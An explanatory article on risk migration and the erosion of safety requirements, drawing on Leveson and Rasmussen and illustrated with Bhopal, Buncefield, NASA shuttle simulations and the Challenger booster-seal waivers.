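# Risk migration and the erosion of safety requirements over a system's lifetime

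## What a safety requirement is and who keeps it in force

Risk migration is the gradual movement of a working system towards a state in which an accident is more likely. The idea comes from safety engineering, which tries to prevent accidents in aircraft, chemical plants, hospitals and other systems that combine machines with people and organisations. Engineers usually approve such a system based on requirements they set while designing it, such as a maximum temperature, a minimum distance between aircraft, or a check that someone must make before each start. The system then runs for years or decades. Its owners cut budgets, its operators find quicker ways to work, its software changes and the town around it grows. Some of the original requirements erode, meaning that they lose their force, and risk can rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

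Much of the vocabulary for describing this comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The rule that a tank of toxic liquid must never be more than half full is enough to explain it. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) cites this rule from the operating manual of the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, where methyl isocyanate escaped in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The example below uses a simpler tank than those at Bhopal, with one pump, one inlet valve, one level gauge and one operator. The tank's designers worked out that the liquid needs the upper half of the tank as room to expand if it warms up.

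### Hazards and the limits that prevent them

A hazard, as defined by Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, is a state of the system itself that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. She writes it almost as a sum:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident

For the tank, the hazard is the escape of toxic liquid. Whether anyone then dies depends on the wind and on how many people live downwind, which the tank's designers don't control. Under Leveson's definition, an aircraft flying too close to a mountain is a hazard, although people in aviation often call the mountain itself the hazard. The definition also excludes any state the system must be in to do its job. For example, an aircraft in the air might crash, but flight isn't a hazard because an air traffic system needs aircraft to fly. Designers can try to prevent two aircraft from getting closer than the minimum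 separation, so that state does count as a hazard.

The boundary between a system and its surroundings is a choice. If the designers draw it at the plant fence, the houses outside belong to the surroundings. If a local authority draws it around the whole district, zoning rules and evacuation plans become part of the safety design too. Leveson advises including whatever the people designing the system can control.

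A safety requirement restates a hazard as a limit on the system's behaviour. Leveson usually calls it a "safety constraint". For example, designers derive "the tank must never be more than half full" from "toxic liquid must not escape", and then derive limits on the parts: the valve must shut before the liquid reaches the halfway mark, the gauge must show the true level, and the operator must not accept a delivery larger than the free space. A technician who sees only the valve setting may not know what it is for. Requirements can also conflict. Train doors must stay shut between stations, but they must open if passengers need to escape a burning carriage between stations, so designers have to decide in advance which requirement takes priority and when.

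Enforcing a safety requirement is different from making the parts reliable. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but is safe to fire only in the desert. Similarly, an inlet valve that opens on every command is reliable, but it will overfill the tank if it is told to open at the wrong time.

### The safety control structure

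A passive control enforces a limit without anyone having to act. An overflow pipe at half height, for example, keeps the level down by draining liquid into an empty second tank. An active control needs someone or something to detect the rising level, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the liquid escapes. Active controls can fail in many more ways, but designers often have good reasons to prefer them, since they can weigh less, work over long distances and allow more flexible designs.

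Active controls also need people to look after them. Somebody has to buy the gauge, test it, train the operator who reads it and decide what happens when it breaks. Leveson calls the whole arrangement the safety control structure. It includes all the people, organisations, rules and devices that enforce the safety requirements, and the feedback between them. Instructions, standards and budgets pass down through it, and measurements, incident reports and complaints pass up. It has one branch for developers and another for operators, and the developers have to tell the operators how they assumed the system would be used.

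The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, shows how far up such a structure can reach. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 and the depot blew up. Over 40 people were injured and nobody died, according to *Buncefield response*, a page from HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator. HSE and the Environment Agency secured convictions against five companies. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) applies Leveson's method of accident analysis. Its control structure starts with a valve, a level gauge and a high-level switch. Above them are the control-room supervisor, the operations manager and the terminal manager, then the board of the site company, the head office of the oil company Total and the duties set by a European directive on industrial hazards. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre's diagram of the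 accident, the site company had no operations staff of its own; Total ran the operations. Leveson insists that each requirement has someone responsible for it, with the authority to act, but she does not insist on any particular arrangement, or even on a government regulator.

### What a controller needs

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explaining an accident means finding which safety requirement the system violated and why the controls did not enforce it. A controller is anyone or anything that steers a process, from a thermostat to a chief executive. According to control theory, it needs a goal, a means of acting, feedback on the actual state of the process, and a model of the process. If any one of these is missing, the controller can fail to enforce a safety requirement, such as keeping a tank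 from overflowing.

Without the goal, the operator has a valve, a gauge and an instruction to empty every delivery lorry as fast as possible, but nobody has mentioned the half-full mark. The tank fills to the top even though all the equipment works. The same thing happens in software when a requirement never reaches the programmers.

Now suppose the operator knows the limit and sees the level pass it, but has no means of acting because the valve has jammed. An organisation can create the same problem by allowing a safety officer to report an overfilled tank but not to stop a delivery.

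The trouble at Buncefield was a lack of feedback. The official report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes two forms of level control on the tank: a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch meant to stop the filling automatically if the level rose too high. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), the gauge stuck that night, as it had done repeatedly since its servicing in August, and the switch was inoperable. Elliott counts 14 gauge faults in three months and finds that the defects weren't communicated, although the site had a defect log that should have carried them from the control room to the operations manager. The manager therefore lacked feedback about the gauge, and the supervisor who relied on it lacked feedback about the tank. False feedback can be worse than no feedback. In several major accidents,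 including Three Mile Island, operators ordered a valve to move and saw a signal that it had moved, but the wiring could show only that the valve had received power.

The process model is the controller's representation of the state and behaviour of the thing it controls. In a thermostat it is a temperature and a set point; in a person it is a mental picture. An operator who has an accurate gauge but thinks a four-metre tank is six metres tall will stop the pump at three metres and believe the tank is half full. At Buncefield, the Joint Research Centre records, the staff coped with the sticking gauge by timing the filling with alarm clocks. This replaced a measurement with a calculation that holds only while petrol flows in at the expected rate. Leveson gives other cases. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port thinking the car-deck doors were shut. The software of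 NASA's Mars Polar Lander treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines during the descent.

Managers need process models too. The head of a refinery has to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment and whether they still follow the rules. Such models become inaccurate without anyone noticing, because people tend to take years without losses as a sign that risk has fallen. In her 2026 paper, Leveson argues that only the perception of risk has changed in such a period, and that the resulting confidence can increase the real risk.

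This scheme is somewhat circular. If an accident is by definition a failure to enforce some requirement, then every accident counts as a failure of control, and no case could be evidence against the view. The control view is better understood as a set of questions than as a finding about why accidents happen. The questions are useful for what they help an inquiry find. At Buncefield, they lead from a stuck gauge to a defect log and then to a company with no operations staff, both of which an inquiry that stopped at the gauge would have missed.

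### Assumptions underneath the wording

A controller with all four things can still fail to prevent the accident if the requirement itself is wrong. The designers calculated "half full" assuming a particular liquid, a maximum temperature and a certain filling speed. They also assumed that the operators would know what the mark was for. The Flight Safety Foundation (2018) sorts wrong assumptions into those that were incorrect from the start and those that became incorrect over time. Erosion mostly involves the second kind.

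The way a product is used can change, for instance when it is sold to new customers. Leveson writes that the designers of early implanted pacemakers assumed patients would be adults who lay quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began to implant them in children. Surroundings change as well. A company may build a dangerous plant far from any town, and people may then move close to it because they work there or the land is cheap. People's behavior can also change. Leveson imagines a warning light that tells workers when it is unsafe to open the door of a high-voltage cabinet. Over the years, somebody rearranges the workplace and partly hides the light, or workers who find it a nuisance and were never told its purpose find a way around it.

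In all these cases the written requirement does not change. Leveson therefore wants designers to record their assumptions in a form that others can later retrieve and check. Leading indicators (measurements meant to show rising risk before an accident) and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) both depend on such a record.

### Four ways a requirement loses force

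The simplest way a safety requirement lapses is that people stop following it. If a tank must be no more than half full, operators might fill it to 60 per cent on busy days. Nothing happens, and after a year 60 per cent is normal. Leveson reports that the Bhopal plant did not follow its half-full rule, or the rule that a refrigeration unit must keep the chemical cool.

An organisation may also formally waive a requirement. For example, while a second tank is under repair, a manager gives written permission to fill the first to 70 per cent. The rule stays in the manual and the exception is recorded, which is more honest than ignoring the rule, but an exception is easy to renew. NASA waived requirements on the space shuttle in this way, flight after flight. In Leveson's view, an organisation that cannot do its work within a requirement should redesign the controls instead of extending the waiver.

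Somebody may also rewrite the requirement itself, for example by raising the tank's fill limit in the manual to two-thirds. At Bhopal, the plant turned off the refrigeration unit, most likely to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. The alarm then stayed silent at the new, higher temperature and no longer gave early warning. Rewriting can be legitimate, however. Designers may have good reason to raise a fill limit if they have redone the calculation for a liquid that expands less. Raising it only to store more, without a new analysis, erodes the requirement.

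Finally, people can fully meet a requirement that no longer prevents the hazard. The plant starts to store a different liquid that needs two-thirds of the tank left empty so that it can expand. The operators still keep the tank exactly half full, as the manual specifies, and the tank bursts on the first hot day.

Some of these are easier for an inspector to notice than others. The inspector can find operators who ignore the limit by comparing the actual levels with the manual, and can find waivers by searching the files. To catch a rewritten limit, the inspector needs the old manual as well as the new one. None of these checks will reveal an outdated limit, because every reading complies with it. Someone must also correct the problems an inspection finds. An audit at Bhopal two years before the disaster listed most of the practices that led directly to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure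 that anyone corrected them.

An operator can depart from the manual without violating a safety requirement. If the requirement is that a tank never goes above half full, an operator who opens the valves in a different order but stays within that limit has changed the procedure and still met the requirement. Leveson would allow people a good deal of freedom in how they meet a safety requirement, but would not allow them to violate it.

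### Two meanings of risk migration

By "migration", Leveson means the movement of a whole organisation towards higher risk as conflicting goals lead people to relax one safeguard after another. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had argued in 1997 that this movement is systematic. At the tank, it would mean a higher fill level, an overdue gauge test and a night shift one operator short, all in the same year.

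"Risk migration" can also mean that risk moves from one part of a system, or one party, to another. Suppose the company keeps its tank half full by paying a haulier to hold the surplus in lorries parked beside a road. The plant is now safer, but the haulier's drivers and the people who live along the road face a new risk. The total risk may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Leveson mentions a financial example. One explanation offered for the crisis of 2009 is that when investment banks became public companies, risk shifted to shareholders and others who had little control over the people taking it.

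The two can contribute to each other, since a manager who no longer stands to lose from an overfilled tank has less reason to keep the level down. But showing that a whole system has migrated requires evidence that an accident became more likely, while evidence of who would now bear the loss is enough to show that risk has changed hands.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI systems. One is that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, and that good design or monitoring can counter this. He argues that no technical choice about the model or algorithm can by itself make an AI system safe, because the hazards also depend on the people who use the system and the institutions around it.

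## Why systems tend to move towards higher risk

Rasmussen's explanation of migration starts with how people do ordinary work. After several decades studying industrial accidents at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, he no longer believed that a list of human errors could explain them. Instructions specify what people should achieve but leave open much of how and when they do it, and the people who write them cannot foresee everything else that will be happening that day. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) points out that civil servants can strike by following the rules. Even operators of nuclear power plants repeatedly modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons. An investigator can therefore easily find a broken rule after an accident, but people may have broken the same rule for years without harm.

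Rasmussen wanted a model of what moves behaviour in one direction over time. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* credits him with describing how competition and economic pressure move systems towards high risk, while most engineers thought of the systems they built as static.

### Three boundaries and the pressures between them

Rasmussen describes work as a point moving within a space that has three boundaries. The first is economic failure, where a way of working costs more than the organisation can bear. The second is unacceptable workload, where people cannot or will not keep up. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which people may lose control of the process and have an accident. At the tank from the previous section, a company that paid six people to watch one gauge might go bankrupt, and a lone operator who measured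 the level by hand every minute would soon be exhausted. If the operator overfills the tank, the liquid may escape.

Managers push the work away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost. Workers avoid excessive workload by looking for easier methods. Together, these pressures move the work towards the limit of safe operation, even if nobody wants more risk or knowingly accepts it.

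Work also varies from day to day, because people improvise when a delivery arrives late, a gauge sticks or a colleague is ill. Rasmussen compares these small variations to Brownian movement, the random motion of the molecules in a gas. They give people constant chances to discover cheaper and easier ways to work. Once the work is close to the boundary of safe operation, an ordinary variation can also carry it across, so the act that sets off a disaster often looks trivial. Rasmussen thinks that if someone had prevented that act, another would very likely have set off the accident later.

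Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but they work only while they last, because the pressures they oppose never stop. In Rasmussen's diagram, they create a perceived boundary some way inside the real one, and the distance between the two is the margin for error. According to *Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety, deliberately crossing this marginal boundary breaks the organisation's social norms. People who notice that they have crossed it by accident hurry back, and often call the episode a near miss. An organisation working far inside the margin tends to drift back towards it, because the extra cost and effort are hard to sustain when there are no accidents.

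The perceived boundary can also move, as when tank operators come to treat 60 per cent full as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the standard because it has not yet caused a disaster.

Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that the pressures from managers and workers often prevail because organisations measure performance over weeks or months but observe safety only over years. Cancelling an inspection produces a saving in this year's accounts, whereas nobody can see the accident that the inspection would have prevented. Accidents and regulators push organisations back towards thoroughness, but Marais notes that this effect fades as people forget the accident or wait for the next inspection.

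As evidence for migration, Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl, the British chemical plant at Flixborough and the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge. He concludes that these accidents came from a systematic migration under competitive pressure to cut costs, rather than from a coincidence of independent errors. The four cases are weak evidence for a general tendency because the sample includes no organisation that faced the same pressures and stayed safe. Chernobyl also fits this explanation poorly, because a Soviet state power station had production targets but no commercial competitors.

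### How several safeguards decay together

Defence in depth uses several independent safeguards against the same accident, so that one can fail without harm. Rasmussen expects such defences to degenerate wherever cost pressure dominates. If a tank's alarm is broken, its overflow pipe, automatic valve and operator can still prevent an overflow, so a manager who postpones the alarm's repair saves money and sees no bad result.

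A hypothetical plant has four safeguards against an overflow, which are assumed to fail independently of one another. Each year there are 1,000 events, which engineers call demands, that would cause an overflow if all four safeguards failed. Each safeguard fails on 1 demand in 100, so all four fail together on (1/100)⁴ of demands, or 1 in 100 million. At that rate, the plant would have one overflow every 100,000 years on average.

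Now suppose each safeguard deteriorates until it fails on 1 demand in 10. All four then fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, which means one accident every ten years on average. The risk is 10,000 times higher, but the chance of five years without an accident is still (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent.

| Safeguards that have slipped | Average time between accidents | Chance of five clean years |
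|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years | 99.995% |
| One | 10,000 years | 99.95% |
| Two | 1,000 years | 99.5% |
| Three | 100 years | 95% |
| Four | 10 years | 61% |

A manager can therefore learn very little from five years without an accident. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that all four safeguards are sound or that all four have slipped. After those five years, she should still put the chance that they have slipped at 38 per cent.

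The effect of one person's decision also depends on what everyone else has done. Letting the first safeguard slip adds about one accident in 11,000 years, while letting the fourth slip adds about one in 11 years, even though the people responsible may have made exactly the same decision. In Rasmussen's terms, the boundary of safe behaviour for one person depends on how far others have weakened their own defences.

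His diagram of the 1987 Zeebrugge accident, in which the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, shows how hard this is for the people involved to see. The shipyard had added equipment, trucking companies routinely sent overweight loads, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Operations managers pressed the crew to work faster. People in separate departments and companies made these decisions, and none of them could easily judge the state of the ship's defences as a whole.

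Safeguards in real plants are rarely independent, so these plants can be more dangerous than the table suggests. If a power cut disabled all four safeguards on 1 demand in 10,000, the plant would have about one accident in ten years, even though each safeguard still failed only about once in 100 demands. A budget cut that reduces maintenance throughout the plant could have a similar effect.

If a safeguard is needed 1,000 times a year and its failure rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, its failures rise from ten a year to a hundred, and anyone who counts them will notice long before an accident. Rasmussen relies on this kind of check for systems whose accidents are too rare to learn from. Operators measure how often each defence fails and compare the result with the designers' assumptions.

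### Bhopal

The plant at Bhopal was losing money, and Union Carbide ordered it to cut costs. According to Leveson, the company did not consider how the cuts might conflict with safety. The plant's defences included refrigeration to keep the methyl isocyanate cool, a temperature alarm, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it off.

The plant switched off the refrigeration and raised the alarm threshold to match, which in effect removed two defences with one decision. The worked example assumes that one decision cannot remove two defences. Maintenance also shrank. Valves leaked, gauges were often wrong, and when someone in a critical job called in sick, nobody filled in. Workers cleaned filters without inserting slip blinds, the plates that close off a pipe during work on it. Training and staff qualifications declined too.

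An audit two years before the disaster listed the leaking valves, the bad gauges and the cleaning of filters without slip blinds. It also found the alarms, scrubber and flare tower inoperable or inadequate. The year before the disaster, a similar accident killed one person, and the plant did nothing about the hazardous operation that caused it.

In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson argue that the Bhopal plant had been moving towards high risk for many years before the gas leak of December 1984, and that by then almost any change in usual behaviour could have led to an accident. They were responding to the Indian government's explanation, which blamed improperly performed maintenance. They put the toll at at least 2,000 deaths, 10,000 permanent disabilities and 200,000 injuries.

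Bhopal fits Rasmussen's account of cost pressure and decaying defences, but auditors had seen most of the decay. A better warning system would have helped only if somebody with the authority to spend money had acted on its warnings, and the company had already failed to act on an audit report.

### Why people may use up a wider margin

Rasmussen doubts that engineers can stop work from migrating towards a boundary just by moving the boundary further away, because people adapt to the new margin as they did to the old one. One of his examples is anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. He cites traffic research in which drivers compensated for the improvement, and a similar finding about separate bicycle paths. A driver with better brakes might go faster or brake later, using some of the extra safety to save time.

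The psychologist Gerald Wilde called this kind of adaptation risk homeostasis, arguing that people try to keep the risk they perceive at a stable level. Rasmussen thinks drivers respond more directly to how the car handles and, without estimating risk, stay close to the point where they would lose control. This gives designers more options, since they can change how clearly a driver feels that the point is near.

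A wider margin could even make things worse. An old car might start to slide gently, giving its driver time to slow down. A redesigned car might hold the road at higher speeds but then lose its grip all at once, leaving drivers who have adapted to the higher speed with less chance to recover. Rasmussen doesn't claim that adaptation always cancels the whole benefit of a safety device, and his examples don't establish that it does. How much of the margin people use up has to be measured for each device.

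He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise handling the system near it. At the tank, this might mean a gauge that shows how much room the liquid needs at the current temperature, instead of a painted line whose purpose nobody remembers. He suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring a large margin, which is likely to shrink unpredictably under pressure.

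### When the boundary moves

A safe way of working can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. Leveson uses the term asynchronous evolution for a change in one part of a system without the necessary changes in the parts that depend on it. Suppose the tank's owner installs a pump that works twice as fast but keeps the old valve, which takes thirty seconds to close. The operator starts closing the valve at the same level as before, but twice as much liquid now enters while it closes, and the tank overfills.

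The Zeebrugge accident involved a change of this kind. Operations managers transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the docking procedure changed.

Such mismatches are likely throughout an industry because, according to Rasmussen, technology changes faster than management structures, and laws change more slowly still. He reports that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. Marais and Leveson describe a related feedback loop in which new technology improves performance, which encourages more new technology, while people's understanding of its safety falls further behind.

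Asynchronous evolution can occur without Rasmussen's pressures towards low cost and little effort. An owner willing to spend money can cause it with an expensive upgrade. Changing the dependent part as well, as the Bhopal plant did with its alarm, doesn't solve the problem by itself. Somebody has to work out again whether the parts still prevent the hazard in their new combination.

### What simulations can show

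Rasmussen's 1997 model is a diagram without numbers. Other researchers have worked out what such ideas imply using system dynamics, which represents an organisation as quantities that build up or run down, such as staff experience or public trust, linked by feedback loops and delays. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop counteracts it.

Marais and Leveson use the method to draw common patterns without simulating them. In one, close oversight lowers the accident rate until people start to see the oversight as unnecessary. They then cut it, partly because of budget pressure, so training and inspections decline and risk rises. Because accidents follow only after a delay, the cuts seem harmless at first. In another, a company rewards the workers who report the fewest incidents, so workers stop reporting small ones. Marais and Leveson cite evidence that incentives strongly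 affect reporting. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave immunity from prosecution to pilots who reported near-collisions, reports tripled. After it withdrew the immunity, reports fell by a factor of six.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated NASA's space shuttle programme in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. They began with a small model in which success leads to complacency and budget pressure reduces safety work. Risk in this model rises and falls in cycles. Because it rises gradually while the programme appears to be going well, they concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully at the height of success.

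Their larger model combines nine smaller ones, including models of launch rate, staffing and the ageing of the shuttle. They based it on accident reports, books, interviews and Leveson's long experience with NASA. One simulation increased the share of work that NASA gave to contractors. Risk hardly changed until NASA could no longer oversee the contractors, and then it rose sharply.

They also tested a new body, the Independent Technical Authority, which was meant to protect safety decisions from budget and schedule pressure. They ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In over 75 per cent of runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although complacency gradually weakened it. In the other runs, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. Accidents became frequent, and the overwhelmed safety staff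 issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying. The waivers were a poor early warning because they piled up only once risk was climbing fast.

The 75 per cent figure depends on the structure of the model and on the choice of a 30 per cent range, so it is not NASA's chance of success. The time scale is not a forecast either, since a typical successful run has a serious incident or accident around month 850, about 70 years in, and the real shuttle flew for only 30 years. Dulac and colleagues checked that each of the smaller models behaved sensibly, but they left further validation of the whole model to future work.

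*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's diagram into a simulation and reproduces the drift he described. This is useful mainly as a check on his reasoning, because it shows that the pressures he named can produce that drift on their own. It does not show that hospitals or refineries face those pressures in the proportions the model assumes.

The equations of another model make this limit easy to see. *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* describes an industry with 30 equations and 43 adjustable parameters. As failures become rarer, the regulator trusts the operator more and allows its safety buffer to shrink. The operator, meanwhile, trades safety for productivity at this rate:

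drift rate = (target productivity − actual productivity) / target productivity × safety level / drift delay

To take made-up numbers, if productivity is 10 per cent below target and the drift delay is 20 months, the operator's safety level falls by 0.5 per cent a month, before any improvement from better industry standards or a review after a disaster. The modellers wrote this drift into the equation, so the simulation can't be evidence that operators drift. It can show how drift interacts with a trusting regulator, and which changes in the parameters would prevent a disaster. Testing the equation would require records from real companies showing whether safety work declined when productivity fell short of its target.

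### Is migration inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and they are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safeguards can add more interactions. Perrow's argument does not depend on migration, so it would apply even to a well-funded chemical plant with new equipment on its opening day.

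The high-reliability school studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. Rasmussen describes how a group from Berkeley joined US Navy crews on long missions. On aircraft carriers, they found that the organisation's structure changed with the work. Formal ranks applied at quiet times, duties overlapped during intense operations so that people could catch one another's errors, and emergencies brought a third arrangement. The researchers had expected rapid staff turnover to be a weakness, but concluded that it helped the crews keep learning. They and their colleagues argued that organisations can run hazardous technology with very few accidents if they put safety first, let people on the spot make decisions and build in overlap.

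Marais finds useful insights in both schools but thinks neither is an adequate basis for assessing and managing risk. Redundancy, for example, can fail in ways that engineers don't expect. She and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup that the operator was supposed to open if the main valve stayed shut. As at Three Mile Island, the indicator showed only that the main valve had power, not whether it had opened, so the operator left the backup closed and the system exploded. The engineers had also thought they didn't need to check the wiring because they trusted the backup.

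Leveson argues that migration is predictable and preventable. Organisations in very different industries repeat the same patterns, so designers can plan for them and managers can watch for them. In her 2015 paper, she argues that if most major accidents follow a migration towards higher risk, there should be ways to detect it and intervene. Marais and Leveson do call accidents "inevitable", but only once a system has reached an unsafe state and if no one makes the effort to bring it back.

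Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who writes about "drift into failure", accepts much of Rasmussen's account but is less confident that people will notice in time. Scarcity and competition influence many small decisions that normal people make while doing normal work. Each decision looks reasonable, and the system is too complicated for anyone to see their combined effect. On this view, an organisation cannot simply tell its staff to look out for drift, because the drift consists of things they have good reasons to do.

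These positions are easier to compare once "inevitable" has a time scale. Any system with some chance of an accident will eventually have one, even the plant in the worked example whose four safeguards are all sound. The practical question is whether an organisation can keep the average time between accidents closer to 100,000 years than to ten.

Rasmussen's paper gives a reason to think this depends on the industry. Aircraft crashes, train collisions and hotel fires have happened often enough that people have made systems safer by investigating each accident and improving the design. In these industries, accidents supply some of the pressure towards safety that is missing from everyday work. A nuclear power company can't rely on learning from a series of meltdowns, so it has to create that pressure deliberately. Migration should be hardest to stop where accidents are rare and very large.

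The evidence that systems commonly move towards higher risk is stronger than the evidence that they inevitably do. But it is hard to prove that an organisation has stopped this tendency, because one would expect years without an accident either way. The Berkeley researchers had better evidence than accident counts, since they watched the crews at work and could see errors being caught. Researchers who reconstruct drift usually start from a disaster and work backwards, so critics can object that they recognise the warning signs only because they know the outcome.

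## The space shuttle: warning signs reclassified as acceptable

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven astronauts died each time. In both cases, the part that failed had already violated its design requirements on early flights. Engineers noticed the problem, and NASA discussed it and kept flying. Dated memos, safety ratings and meeting slides show how the people involved justified each decision before they knew the outcome.

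### What the design required of the booster seals

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and close it. If that ring failed, the second was supposed to seal the joint. Thiokol packed the joints with putty to keep hot gas away from both rings.

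The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 NASA document required most parts of the shuttle to be "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could suffer one failure and still end its mission safely. The joint therefore needed a working second ring.

A test that year cast doubt on the second ring. Engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure and found that the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, although Thiokol had calculated that they would press together. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He repeated the objection in memos in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. The Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol did not believe the movement would cause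 significant problems, and the design stayed as it was.

### The first erosion and the first waiver

NASA gives each part a criticality rating based on what would happen if it failed. Criticality 1 means a failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and 1R means the same for a part with a backup. In 1980, NASA rated the booster joint 1R, but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once pressure in the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum.

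On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded the first ring of one joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. Among the boosters NASA recovered, none from a later flight had deeper erosion in the first ring of a joint between segments. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the headquarters review before the next flight.

Further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the second ring, and in December 1982 they changed the rating to Criticality 1. The joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, so NASA needed a waiver to keep using it. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one in March 1983, days before the next launch. Two other NASA managers told the Rogers Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and said people in the programme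 had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

NASA had formally accepted a joint with one reliable seal, but some of those who accepted it still thought that both seals would nearly always work. Glynn Lunney, a manager involved in approving the waiver, said he had assumed that both would work except when an unlucky combination of part sizes left the gap too wide. The waiver does not mention this assumption. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after the rating changed.

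### From no damage to acceptable damage

After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On this basis, NASA approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The original design had allowed no erosion, but NASA would now tolerate a calculated amount. Headquarters also asked for a formal review of the seals by the end of May 1984, but did not receive the final response until August 1985.

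One of the safety checks was making the damage more likely. Workers tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure, but this made holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, 12 per cent of flights had ring problems when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, compared with 56 per cent at 100 and 88 per cent at 200. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, agreed that the test could cause the holes and said this had concerned him. NASA kept the higher pressure because it wanted proof that the first ring could seal.

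In January 1985, a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Hot gas got past the first ring in a joint between segments and heated the second. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page analysis for Marshall's managers included the temperature effect, but the one-page version that reached the headquarters review did not mention temperature.

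The damage was worse on a flight that April. The first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The second ring also eroded but held. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules applied until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur on the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged managers to examine the latest damage and check that it was still within their experience. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level of management, but managers at that level and at headquarters did not know about this one.

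In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-standing problems closed. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote a memo requesting closure of the O-ring problem, although his team was still trying to fix it. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, an entry in the tracking system marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error. Challenger launched five days later, and its review papers included neither the launch constraint nor a seventh waiver of it.

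### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber would be too hard to move into the gap quickly enough. Thiokol had tested how well the rubber followed a metal surface moving away from it. At 100°F it stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But Boisjoly could not say how likely the seals were to fail, and someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

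George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague continued to argue against launching. According to testimony to the Commission, the senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

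Lund said later that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues tried to prove that the seal would fail, but couldn't. Nobody told the top managers responsible for the launch about the argument. The next morning, with the joints at about 31°F (−1°C), a joint in the right booster failed and the shuttle was lost.

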